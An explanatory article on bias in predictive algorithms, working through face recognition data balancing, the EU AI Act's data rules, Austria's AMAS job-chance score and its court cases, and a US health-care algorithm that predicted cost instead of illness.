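*Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) reports that models trained on this collection were still most accurate on white faces. White faces in the training data also improved accuracy for the other groups, so removing them to balance the data can reduce accuracy for every group.

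Equal shares may not be the fairest mixture. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) found that a training set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three groups gave more even accuracy across groups than one with 25% from each, without lowering average accuracy. This may be because some groups need more examples than others. In the learning curves, if one group's $\alpha$ is twice another's and $\beta$ is 0.5, that group needs four times as many examples to bring the first term down to the same level.

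Some face recognition models work well for groups that are underrepresented in their training data. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) examined a network whose training data had five or six white people for every African American. The network separated matching from non-matching pairs at least as well for African Americans as for white people. But when both groups shared a threshold, African Americans had more false matches and fewer missed matches, as expected when all of a group's similarity scores are higher. A separate threshold for each group could correct this, but the operator would have to know or guess the group of everyone in a photograph.

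Image quality doesn't account for the remaining gaps either. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) tested five systems on pictures balanced for quality, and all five still performed differently by age, sex and race, with the largest differences by race.

In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) argue that balancing the data can bring the groups' average scores closer together, but that false matches come from the rare pairs of strangers whose extremely high scores pass the threshold. To reduce these extreme scores, their method chooses which pairs of faces the model compares during training. They report that it improves fairness more than balancing does while keeping accuracy competitive.

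### What EU law asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure, look for gaps, check for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps against any they find.

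These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include identifying people remotely by their faces and many systems for hiring, credit and welfare. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 but left the content of the data duties unchanged. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), who is critical of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

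Article 10 deals more directly with the representation gap than with the other three causes of disadvantage. Its requirement that data be free of errors covers label bias, if someone can recognise the wrong labels. Providers must also state what their data measure, which should expose a proxy target, such as arrests used in place of crimes, but they don't have to find a better one. The article governs data, not match thresholds, so a similar rule would not have settled the British dispute over how many false matches to accept.

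Historical bias is the hardest of the four for such a rule to address. A complete and accurate record of an unequal labour market can be representative. The duty to examine data for bias still applies to it, but Article 10 sets no standard for how equal the groups' outcomes should be, and a provider can't correct the data without choosing one.

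## Austria's job-chance score: accurate records of an unequal labour market

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) used records of this kind to build the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), a model that estimated each unemployed person's chance of finding work. AMS planned to use the estimates in deciding who got which support. It tested the system from 2018 and planned to introduce it nationwide in January 2021, but the Austrian data protection authority banned it a few months before that date. Wrong labels were not the main worry, because AMAS predicted how many days a person would work, a figure available from social insurance records without relying on anyone's opinion.

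### How AMAS sorted jobseekers

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter developed the method at the research firm Synthesis Forschung and described it in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). They defined short-term re-employment as at least 90 days of work without a subsidy within seven months, and long-term re-employment as at least 180 days of work within 24 months. The model placed each jobseeker in one of three groups based on their estimated chances of meeting each definition. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, describe the support that AMS planned for each group.

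| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Mainly help with the job search, with hardly any training or wage subsidies |
| Middle | Everyone else | Frequent contact with advisers and nearly every kind of support |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Cheaper counselling from outside organisations, with costly training and subsidised jobs no longer generally available |

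AMS reasoned that people in the high group would find work anyway and that expensive support did too little for people in the low group. In 2020, training schemes cost about €3,000 per person and non-profit employment projects €9,200. Austria's focus on the middle group was unusual, since most countries with such models use them to find the people most at risk of long-term unemployment and help them sooner.

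Advisers could still move people between groups, existing target groups for support kept their priority, and nobody under 25 could end up in the low group. Accounts differ on how much support the low group would have lost. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in this group had access to 90–95% of support measures and missed only expensive specialist training. Eppel and colleagues describe a plan to keep four costlier kinds of support, including wage subsidies, largely for the middle group. The percentage may count types of measure rather than money, but that only partly reconciles the two accounts.

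To calculate a jobseeker's chance of finding work, AMAS sorted people into cells by sex, age group, citizenship, education, health status, care duties, type of occupation, work history and regional job market. If 25 of the 50 earlier jobseekers in a cell had found work, a new jobseeker in that cell was given a 50% chance. About 49,000 of the 81,000 possible cells were empty. If a cell had fewer than ten people, the system dropped characteristics until the group was large enough. With ten people, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, so a service that handles 1.2 million cases a year can still have too few people with an unusual combination of characteristics to estimate their chances reliably.

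The correct number of cells is 81,000, not the 108,000 that result from multiplying out all the listed options, because AMAS recorded care duties only for women. It therefore counted a father looking after two children as having no care duties.

### Two applicants

Holl and colleagues also published a logistic regression, which approximates the cells with a formula and shows how much each characteristic matters. It adds up a coefficient for everything that applies to a person and converts the total $z$ into a chance:

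$$\text{chance} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two applicants have both completed an apprenticeship, work in services, live in a region with a strong job market, and worked for most of the past four years, with unemployment in only one of those years. For the first, an Austrian man under 30 with no health impairment, the total is $0.10 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 1.03$. The second differs from him in five respects, which the table adds one at a time.

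| Applicant | Coefficient | Total | Short-term chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian man under 30, no impairment | | 1.03 | 74% |
| Woman instead of man | −0.14 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Has care duties | −0.15 | 0.74 | 68% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 0.61 | 65% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Has a health impairment | −0.67 | −0.11 | 47% |

With the same training and work history, her chance is 27 percentage points lower than his. If she were 50 or older, the age coefficient would be −0.70 and her chance would be 34%. Citizens of other EU countries have a coefficient of +0.16 compared with Austrians.

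The formula triggered most of the public criticism of AMAS, but a lower score did not always mean less help. The man, at 74%, is in the high group and would get little support. The woman falls below 66% once her age is included, so she is in the middle group, where AMS planned to spend most. She would lose support only if her long-term chance fell below 25%, but the published coefficients cover only the short-term chance. Kayser-Bril (2019) notes in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that AMS had released just two of the model's 96 versions. AMS ran a separate version for each combination of two definitions of re-employment, twelve lengths of unemployment, and four populations with more or less complete records.

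### Why an accurate model must reproduce the gap

Suppose that $n$ people share a cell, that a share $\bar{y}$ of them found work, and that a model gives them all the same chance $p$. With $y_i = 1$ for a person who found work and 0 for one who didn't, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p)^2 = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + (p - \bar{y})^2.$$

The model can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if $p$ equals $\bar{y}$. If a smaller share of women than men found work in two otherwise identical cells, the best predictions therefore differ by the difference between those shares.

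A regression can't fit every cell perfectly, but it reproduces the overall gap all the same. When a logistic regression fits its training data as well as it can (by maximum likelihood, the method used here), its predictions $\hat{p}_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i} x_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat{p}_i) = 0$$

for every column $j$. In the sex column, $x_{ij}$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, so only women remain in the sum. Their predicted chances must add up to the number of women who actually found work. The constant imposes the same condition on all jobseekers together, and hence on men. So the average predicted chance matches the recorded rate for each sex, however badly the model fits individuals, and the gap between the two averages is exactly the gap in the records. The same goes for any other group with its own column. The match carries over to new jobseekers as long as the labour market and the mix of people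 stay the same.

As with the borrowers who defaulted, the data do not include the reasons for the outcome. A woman whom employers turned down and one who preferred to wait for a better job are both recorded as 0.

The published formula gives young Austrian men with only compulsory schooling, no earlier unemployment and no other disadvantages a 52.5% chance, and women who match them in everything else 49.0%. Suppose there are 1,000 of each and the formula is exactly right. Predicting 50.75% for everybody would raise the average squared error by $0.0175^2$, or 0.0003, from a level of about 0.25. Training therefore produces unequal predictions even though they reduce the error by only roughly 0.1%. An employment service that wanted equal scores in this case could have them with almost no loss of accuracy, although it would slightly overrate the women's chances in the current market.

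### Deleting the sex column

The obvious remedy is to leave sex out. Let $w(x)$ be the share of women among people with the same remaining characteristics $x$, and suppose that women's chances are always $\delta$ below those of men with the same $x$. A model that can't see sex does best by predicting the average for the mixture, which is the men's chance minus $\delta\, w(x)$. Someone whose record looks typical of women loses nearly all of $\delta$, whether or not she is a woman. The part of the gap that returns by this route is

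$$\delta \times \big(\text{average } w \text{ among women} - \text{average } w \text{ among men}\big).$$

The term in brackets is 0 if the other columns contain no information about a person's sex and 1 if they are always enough to determine it. It was 0.36 in the earlier example of promotions and addresses.

The care column in AMAS was an unusually good clue to gender, since everyone with a "yes" was a woman. If half of all jobseekers are women and 30% of those women have care duties, then 41% of the people with a "no" are women. The average of $w$ is 0.59 for women and 0.41 for men, so this column alone restores 18% of the deleted gap. Women with care duties still lose the whole of $\delta$, while everyone else, including men, loses 41% of it.

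Time out of work lowers the score more than being female does. Anyone who has worked for less than three quarters of the past four years gets a coefficient of −0.74, five times the size of the one for being female. If the woman at 71% in the table had spent more than a year of that period looking after a child instead of working, her chance would be 54%. Deleting the sex column would not remove that drop of 17 percentage points. A developer could delete work history too, but AMS said in its reply to questions about the model that previous employment had the strongest influence of all, so the score would be much less useful without it.

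Deleting the columns for sex and care duties can even reduce the support women get. The woman aged 30 to 49 with care duties and Austrian citizenship has a job-chance score of 65%, which puts her in the middle group. A model refitted without those columns would give her about 69% and move her to the high group, if nothing else in her record pointed to her sex or care duties. If employers really are less likely to hire her, the new score overstates her chance, and she loses priority for training.

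### Does the score only describe the market?

AMS defended AMAS as a measurement. In its reply it stressed that it had wanted to estimate people's chances as accurately as possible, and in material for jobseekers it described the score as a second opinion for advisers. On this view employers and circumstances cause the gap, and an adviser who doesn't know about it is less able to help. According to Kayser-Bril, Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, didn't deny that the model discriminated. He replied that AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in the low group. Eppel and colleagues' reconstruction of AMAS for 2014 to 2017 fits the second point, since the share of women was highest in the middle group. The low group, with 28% of the unemployed, had exceptionally many people who were older, had health problems or had little education.

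Critics accepted the score's description of the labour market but objected to its use. Paola Lopez, then a doctoral candidate in mathematics at the University of Vienna, wrote in 2019 that the algorithm simply mirrors the discrimination that groups face in the Austrian labour market. According to Kayser-Bril's summary, Lopez also found that the thresholds followed from technical considerations, not employment policy, and could have been very different. Holl and colleagues do say that they considered the share of correct predictions when they set the limits of 66% and 25%. In *Der AMS-Algorithmus*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) studied AMAS as both a social and a technical system, which includes examining what happens to a jobseeker after an adviser receives the score.

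Decisions based on the score can make its predictions come true. Suppose the members of two cells have identical prospects: 20% find work under the long-term definition without support, and 30% with it. In the years covered by the data, AMS happened to support 40% of the people in one cell and 60% in the other, so their recorded success rates are 24% and 26%. The first cell falls below the 25% limit, so its members lose their support and its recorded rate drops to 20%. The second cell goes into the middle group, and if AMS now supports everyone in it, its rate rises to 30%. The rates are then ten points apart, although the two cells had the same prospects. An auditor who compared later scores with later outcomes would find the scores accurate for both cells.

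Such a score therefore doesn't measure a person's chances independently of what the employment service does. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AMAS, whose estimates assume that advisers will keep distributing support as they did before.

The size of the harm depends on whether support works for people with low chances. Eppel and colleagues tested this in a study commissioned by the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, which represent employees. They worked out which group each jobseeker from 2014 to 2017 would have belonged to, matched people who received support with similar people who didn't, and tracked everyone's employment for up to five years. Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in social enterprises raised employment more in the low group than in the middle one. Grants for course fees raised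 it by about the same number of percentage points in both groups. Only training from outside providers raised it more in the middle group, and the low group still gained more relative to its starting point.

AMS may have got the opposite impression from looking at how many people had jobs after receiving support. If 60% of supported people in the middle group find work and 50% would have done so anyway, support adds 10 percentage points. If the figures in the low group are 35% and 20%, support adds 15 points, even though far fewer people find work. Allocating support efficiently requires predicting how much it improves people's chances of finding work. AMAS instead predicted whether they would find work, and better records can't correct that wrong choice of target.

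Eppel and colleagues compared matched groups rather than running a randomised trial, so unrecorded differences such as motivation could have affected their estimates. Their results are still the best evidence on this point, and they undermine AMS's main reason for moving money away from the low group. People in that group stood to lose a lot of support, because they held 58% of the subsidised places in social enterprises and other non-profit projects from 2014 to 2017.

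### Young jobseekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of AMAS's fairness on real jobseekers' data. They used a survey of young people who had registered as unemployed in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to administrative records. Selecting those under 25 left 678 people. They set aside 30% of these, about 200, for testing and rebuilt AMAS's young-adult model from its published coefficients. Young people couldn't be placed in the low group, so the model only sorted them into the middle group, which would get priority for support, and the high group, which would not.

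The reconstruction misclassified 33% of the test group. Half of those it classed as having high chances didn't find work under the short-term definition, whereas AMS's documentation reported an error of 27%. The model also missed 85% of those who did find work. Only about a third of these young people found work under that definition, so putting everyone in the middle group would have been right about as often as AMAS.

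The pattern by sex was the reverse of what most critics had expected. Young women in the data found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points in the test group. AMAS widened the gap to 19 points in the share it rated as having high chances. The published measures imply that it placed about 21% of the women in the high group but less than 2% of the men. Among people who did not find work and so could have used support, it wrongly placed women in the high group 19 points more often than men.

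Part of the explanation lies in the version for young adults, where being female has a coefficient of +0.20, not −0.14. Consider a man and a woman aged 20 to 24 who both went to vocational school, work in services, live in the third type of region and were unemployed at some point in two of the past four years. On registering, he has a chance of 62% and she has 67%. He gets priority for support and she doesn't. If she had a child, a coefficient of −1.05 would cut her chance to 41% and she would get it too. (A footnote describes these coefficients as base-10 logarithms, but that would mean vocational school multiplies the odds of finding work by more than 12. Natural logarithms, which make it three, are much more plausible.)

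The rest comes from the threshold. An accurate model reproduces the recorded gap in average scores, but AMS wanted to divide people at 66%, and few young people scored that high. A moderate gap in scores can then become a very large gap in pass rates, as with the strict filters for web text.

Achterhold and colleagues also trained a new logistic regression on their own data and tried four corrections. The first was reweighting. The second replaced each record with a version that hides the person's sex as far as possible. The third limited the link between sex and the score during training. The fourth kept the model unchanged but altered some of its decisions so that error rates became similar for both sexes. The table shows the results, with gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means a higher rate for women.

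| Model | Accuracy | False discovery rate | False positive rate | Gap in high-group placement | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 50% | 7% | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| AMAS, decisions changed afterwards | 64% | 62% | 11% | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| New regression | 69% | 45% | 13% | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| New regression, reweighted | 66% | 52% | 11% | 10 | 9 | 10 |
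| New regression, sex hidden in records | 64% | 57% | 19% | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| New regression, limit during training | 66% | 51% | 13% | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| New regression, decisions changed afterwards | 65% | 55% | 17% | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The new regression was the most accurate model and had the largest gaps between groups. Every correction narrowed the gaps, and changing the decisions afterwards narrowed them most. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the methods improved fairness with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

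AMAS is meant to direct support, but changing its decisions afterwards raised the false positive rate from 7% to 11%, so more people who needed help would have gone without it. The change achieved near-equality between men and women largely by making more mistakes about men. Of the people then placed in the high-chance group, 38% found work, which is hardly better than picking names at random.

The test also included only about 200 people, so accuracy has a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the best and worst models. AMAS wrongly placed about ten people in the high group, nearly all of them women. Some people in the sample had already received support. The sample also covers only one city and one age group, so it can't show how AMAS would have treated, for example, a 45-year-old woman in Tyrol.

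Even so, the study makes it harder to describe AMAS simply as a model that lowered women's scores. Being female lowers the score in one version of the model and raises it in another. A high score also meant less support, whereas it is an advantage when a bank or an employer uses it, so a favourable prediction was harmful for a young woman who was going to stay unemployed. Achterhold and colleagues add that women's higher re-employment might come from short-term jobs. A three-month job counts as re-employment, so a woman who moves from one such job to another could be recorded as a success each time and never get the training that might lead to a permanent job.

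### From the 2020 ban to the 2025 ruling

The courts instead considered who was making the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. When the data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, it argued that AMS had no legal authority for such profiling and that the scores could amount to automated decisions even though advisers made the final decision. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020 because it found a legal basis in AMS's public task and regarded the score as only information for advisers (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*).

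Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment on 21 December 2023 and sent the case back. It had waited for the EU's Court of Justice to rule on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. That ruling, two weeks earlier, held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. The Austrian judges accepted that AMS could process the data in general. But they held that telling advisers not to accept the score unquestioningly did not prove that the score had no decisive influence. If it did have such influence, they said, AMS would need a specific law permitting its use, and no such law existed.

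On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of AMS. According to PPC Land, the judges found that advisers always interviewed a jobseeker before assessing their chances, were trained to do so independently, and could change a score without the system changing it back. AMS also monitored how often advisers corrected scores. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that advisers would do so here. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the judges allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

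Advisers' discretion saved AMAS under data protection law, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the system discriminated. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril in 2019 that the model probably breached the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women, and that advisers' discretion "would be no defense".

AMAS no longer existed by the time of the decision, although Eurofound also writes that the decision supports its continued use. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* both report that the project is over because AMS had to delete its data. They carry the same news agency story, so they count as one source, but the story quotes Kopf directly. Kopf said that the ban had covered storing the data as well as using them, and that in autumn 2020 AMS deleted everything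 it had developed, worth about €2.5 million.

The deletion is only part of the reason the project ended. In May 2022, well after the deletion, Eppel and colleagues still described nationwide introduction as AMS's plan, on hold until the courts decided. They had also built a close copy of AMAS from ordinary administrative records, so AMS could presumably have done the same. Kopf's explanation for not reviving the project was that too much time had passed and that one would probably use AI today instead of regression. A newer model that predicted the same outcome from the same records would reproduce the same gap, and a more accurate model would reproduce it more closely.

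## A US health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

AMAS predicted whether people would find work, but AMS needed to know whom its support would help. There was a similar mismatch in a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's health-care costs for the coming year, but its users treated the result as a measure of how ill the patient would be. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

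Cost was a proxy target here. Researchers often call this fault label bias, but the recorded costs were correct. They measured the wrong thing.

### How sick patients were at the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, who received primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital ran a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex illnesses more appointments and extra attention from dedicated nurses. Such programmes are expensive, so the hospital used the algorithm's score to decide who got a place. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's own doctor received background information and a request to consider enrolling them.

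Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs and scores, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the patients' medical records. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year the score predicted. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

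Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers estimated from clinical studies that the difference in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure measures the gap, but no algorithm could be expected to reach it, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only estimate in advance, and never gave a place to a sicker White patient below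 the threshold.

### How accurate costs led to unequal scores

The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict total spending on the patient in the following year.

Spending depends on how much care a person receives as well as how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

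Insured patients can still face barriers to care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, which affect poorer patients most, and to patients' distrust and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. As with the Austrian records, predictions based on accurate data reproduced the disadvantage.

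Suppose that Anna, who is White, and Beth, who is Black, have the same four chronic conditions and need the same treatment. Anna sees her specialists on schedule, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth misses several appointments because she can't get time off work, and her care costs $10,200. The model isn't given their race, but last year's claims show that Beth had fewer specialist visits, so it correctly predicts costs of $12,000 for Anna and $10,200 for Beth. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000, Anna gets a place and Beth doesn't.

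More generally, suppose that a patient with $h$ conditions costs $a h$ in Anna's group and $a h - d$ in Beth's. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives each patient a score $s$ equal to their cost, so patients with the same score have

$$h_{\text{Anna}} = \frac{s}{a}, \qquad h_{\text{Beth}} = \frac{s + d}{a}.$$

At every score, Beth's group has $d/a$ more conditions. If each condition adds $3,000 and the spending gap is $1,800, the difference is 0.6 of a condition. This difference depends only on how the health system spends money, so more training data or a better type of model would not change it.

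### Tests the algorithm would have passed

The usual way to test a predictive model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for cost, and the algorithm did well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With $R$ for the score, $C$ for cost and $H$ for the number of chronic conditions, the results were

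$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}], \qquad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}].$$

An auditor who had only the cost data could check the first relation but not the second.

Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients were above it. A check for statistical parity alone might have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. But Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so an algorithm that selected by illness would have chosen even more of them.

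Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, explains that basic checks on a model cannot reveal that it has the wrong target. Somebody has to state what an ideal algorithm would predict, find the best available measure of that, and compare this measure between people with the same score in different groups.

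### Why a better cost model would not have helped

A less accurate model might have treated Anna and Beth equally. If it used only the number of conditions, which was four for both, and half of such patients cost $12,000 and half $10,200, it would predict $11,100 for both, and both would get a place. Adding last year's specialist visits makes the cost predictions more accurate, but Beth then loses her place.

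In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained a model to predict cost without using race. They used a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released because the real records are confidential. At the threshold for referral to a doctor, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model made the costs equal but widened the gap in illness, so someone who checked only costs could think the problem had been fixed.

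In the original system, Black patients in the top 5% cost about 4% more than White patients with similar scores, so a perfect cost model would have raised Black patients' scores slightly. That correction would still have left most of the gap in illness, since Black patients at the enrolment threshold had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

Developers who have only a proxy to train on may do better with fewer inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a developer should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Distance from a clinic could be such a feature if people who live further away are sicker but cost less. A model trained on cost would then use distance to lower their scores. For the paper's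 2023 version, the researchers trained simple and complex models on cost in the released health data and checked how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. They concluded that leaving out predictors can improve both accuracy and equity.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues' own fix was to change what the model predicts. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race as an input, on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

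| Target | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also had 14.8% of all active conditions, up from 10.5%. They accounted for a smaller share of total costs, which matters to an insurer looking for its most expensive patients. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the chronic-conditions model was almost as good as the total-cost model at identifying patients with avoidable costs. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies could choose a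 third model, which predicts avoidable costs. It identified more of those costs than either of the others and selected more Black patients than the total-cost model.

The algorithm's developer then repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer kept the same patients, inputs and training process but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

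Doctors who see a patient's score and history appear to correct only a small part of the problem. Patients enrolled in the hospital's programme were 19.2% Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if the same number of places had gone to the patients with the worst predicted health. The last two figures come from simulations that leave out practical influences on enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends.

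### What the new target leaves out

A chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, and patients who struggle to get appointments are less likely to be diagnosed, so the new target may carry some of the old disadvantage. Suppose doctors have diagnosed 90% of the conditions in Anna's group and 80% of those in Beth's. Patients with four conditions would then have, on average, 3.6 on record in Anna's group and 3.2 in Beth's, a gap of 11%, compared with 15% for cost. If the hospital's records were incomplete in the same way, the original study also underestimated the disparity. The 4.8 and 3.8 recorded conditions at the enrolment threshold would correspond to 6.0 and 4.2 actual conditions.

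*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses, using age, ethnicity and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The inputs can also reflect access to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis appeared to predict strokes. Neither is relevant to strokes, but both are common in the records of people who see doctors often.

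The *Playbook* acknowledges this limit and recommends checking several measures of health. Blood pressure and blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they too are available only for patients who come in for care. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, considers some measurement bias inevitable. Still, the developer's results suggest that a flawed measure of illness can be much better than cost.

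Changing the target also leaves in place the programme's assumption that the people with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues say health systems assume this because estimating each patient's benefit is much harder. The Austrian evidence on who gains from job support shows why the assumption needs testing. To test it, a hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme.

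### Whether others have reproduced the repair

The developer's analysis is the strongest confirmation because it used different patients and far more of them. However, its results come from the original study and cover only the algorithm's scores, not whether more Black patients later received care or became healthier.

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey*, found the same problem in a nationally representative survey. Care-management models trained on the survey data reproduced the bias, and simple mitigation methods narrowed the difference in health between Black and White people in the top tenth of predictions. Because those methods were general ones, the study supports the finding about cost more than it supports this particular repair.

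*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three targets using a tool called AEquity. The tool uses an autoencoder to estimate how many examples a model needs to learn each group's data, and treats a large difference between groups as a warning that the label means different things for them. In a sample of 1,024 patients, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target was total cost. When the target was chronic conditions, there was no statistically clear difference. Among low-risk patients, the estimates differed for every target, but least for chronic conditions.

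This is only indirect support for the choice of target, because the tool compares patterns in the data, not how ill people are. It also re-examines Obermeyer and colleagues' case, so it can't show that the repair works elsewhere. The *Playbook* says that its team has replicated the original study with other partners. In one related project, an emergency department's triage system, which partly predicts how many resources a patient will use, was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. None of these studies followed patients after a health system changed its target, so although there is good evidence that the repair improves scores, its effect on care remains largely untested.

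### Rules and tests for choosing a target

Regulators have paid more attention to training data and inputs than to targets. Gulamali and colleagues note that guidance from American and European medicines regulators stresses representative data, which would not have corrected a cost target. In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that looked only for race among the inputs would have missed the cost algorithm. The algorithm's use of age and sex could bring it under this duty, but the rule doesn't specifically require a check that a tool predicts the right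 thing, whereas the bias checklist includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for part of this question. The developer lists one or more acceptable yes-or-no outcomes $Y_j$ and one outcome $\tilde{Y}$ that the model should not be predicting, such as race or a different illness. After adjusting the scores to each outcome, the test checks whether the average penalty $L$ for wrong predictions is higher for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one:

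$$E[L_{\tilde{Y}}] > E[L_{Y_j}] \quad \text{for all } j.$$

In an example about university admissions, the test established this for gender but not for race. When the test doesn't establish it, the result is inconclusive, but Coston argues that developers should then reconsider their choice of target and data instead of adding a fairness penalty to the existing model.

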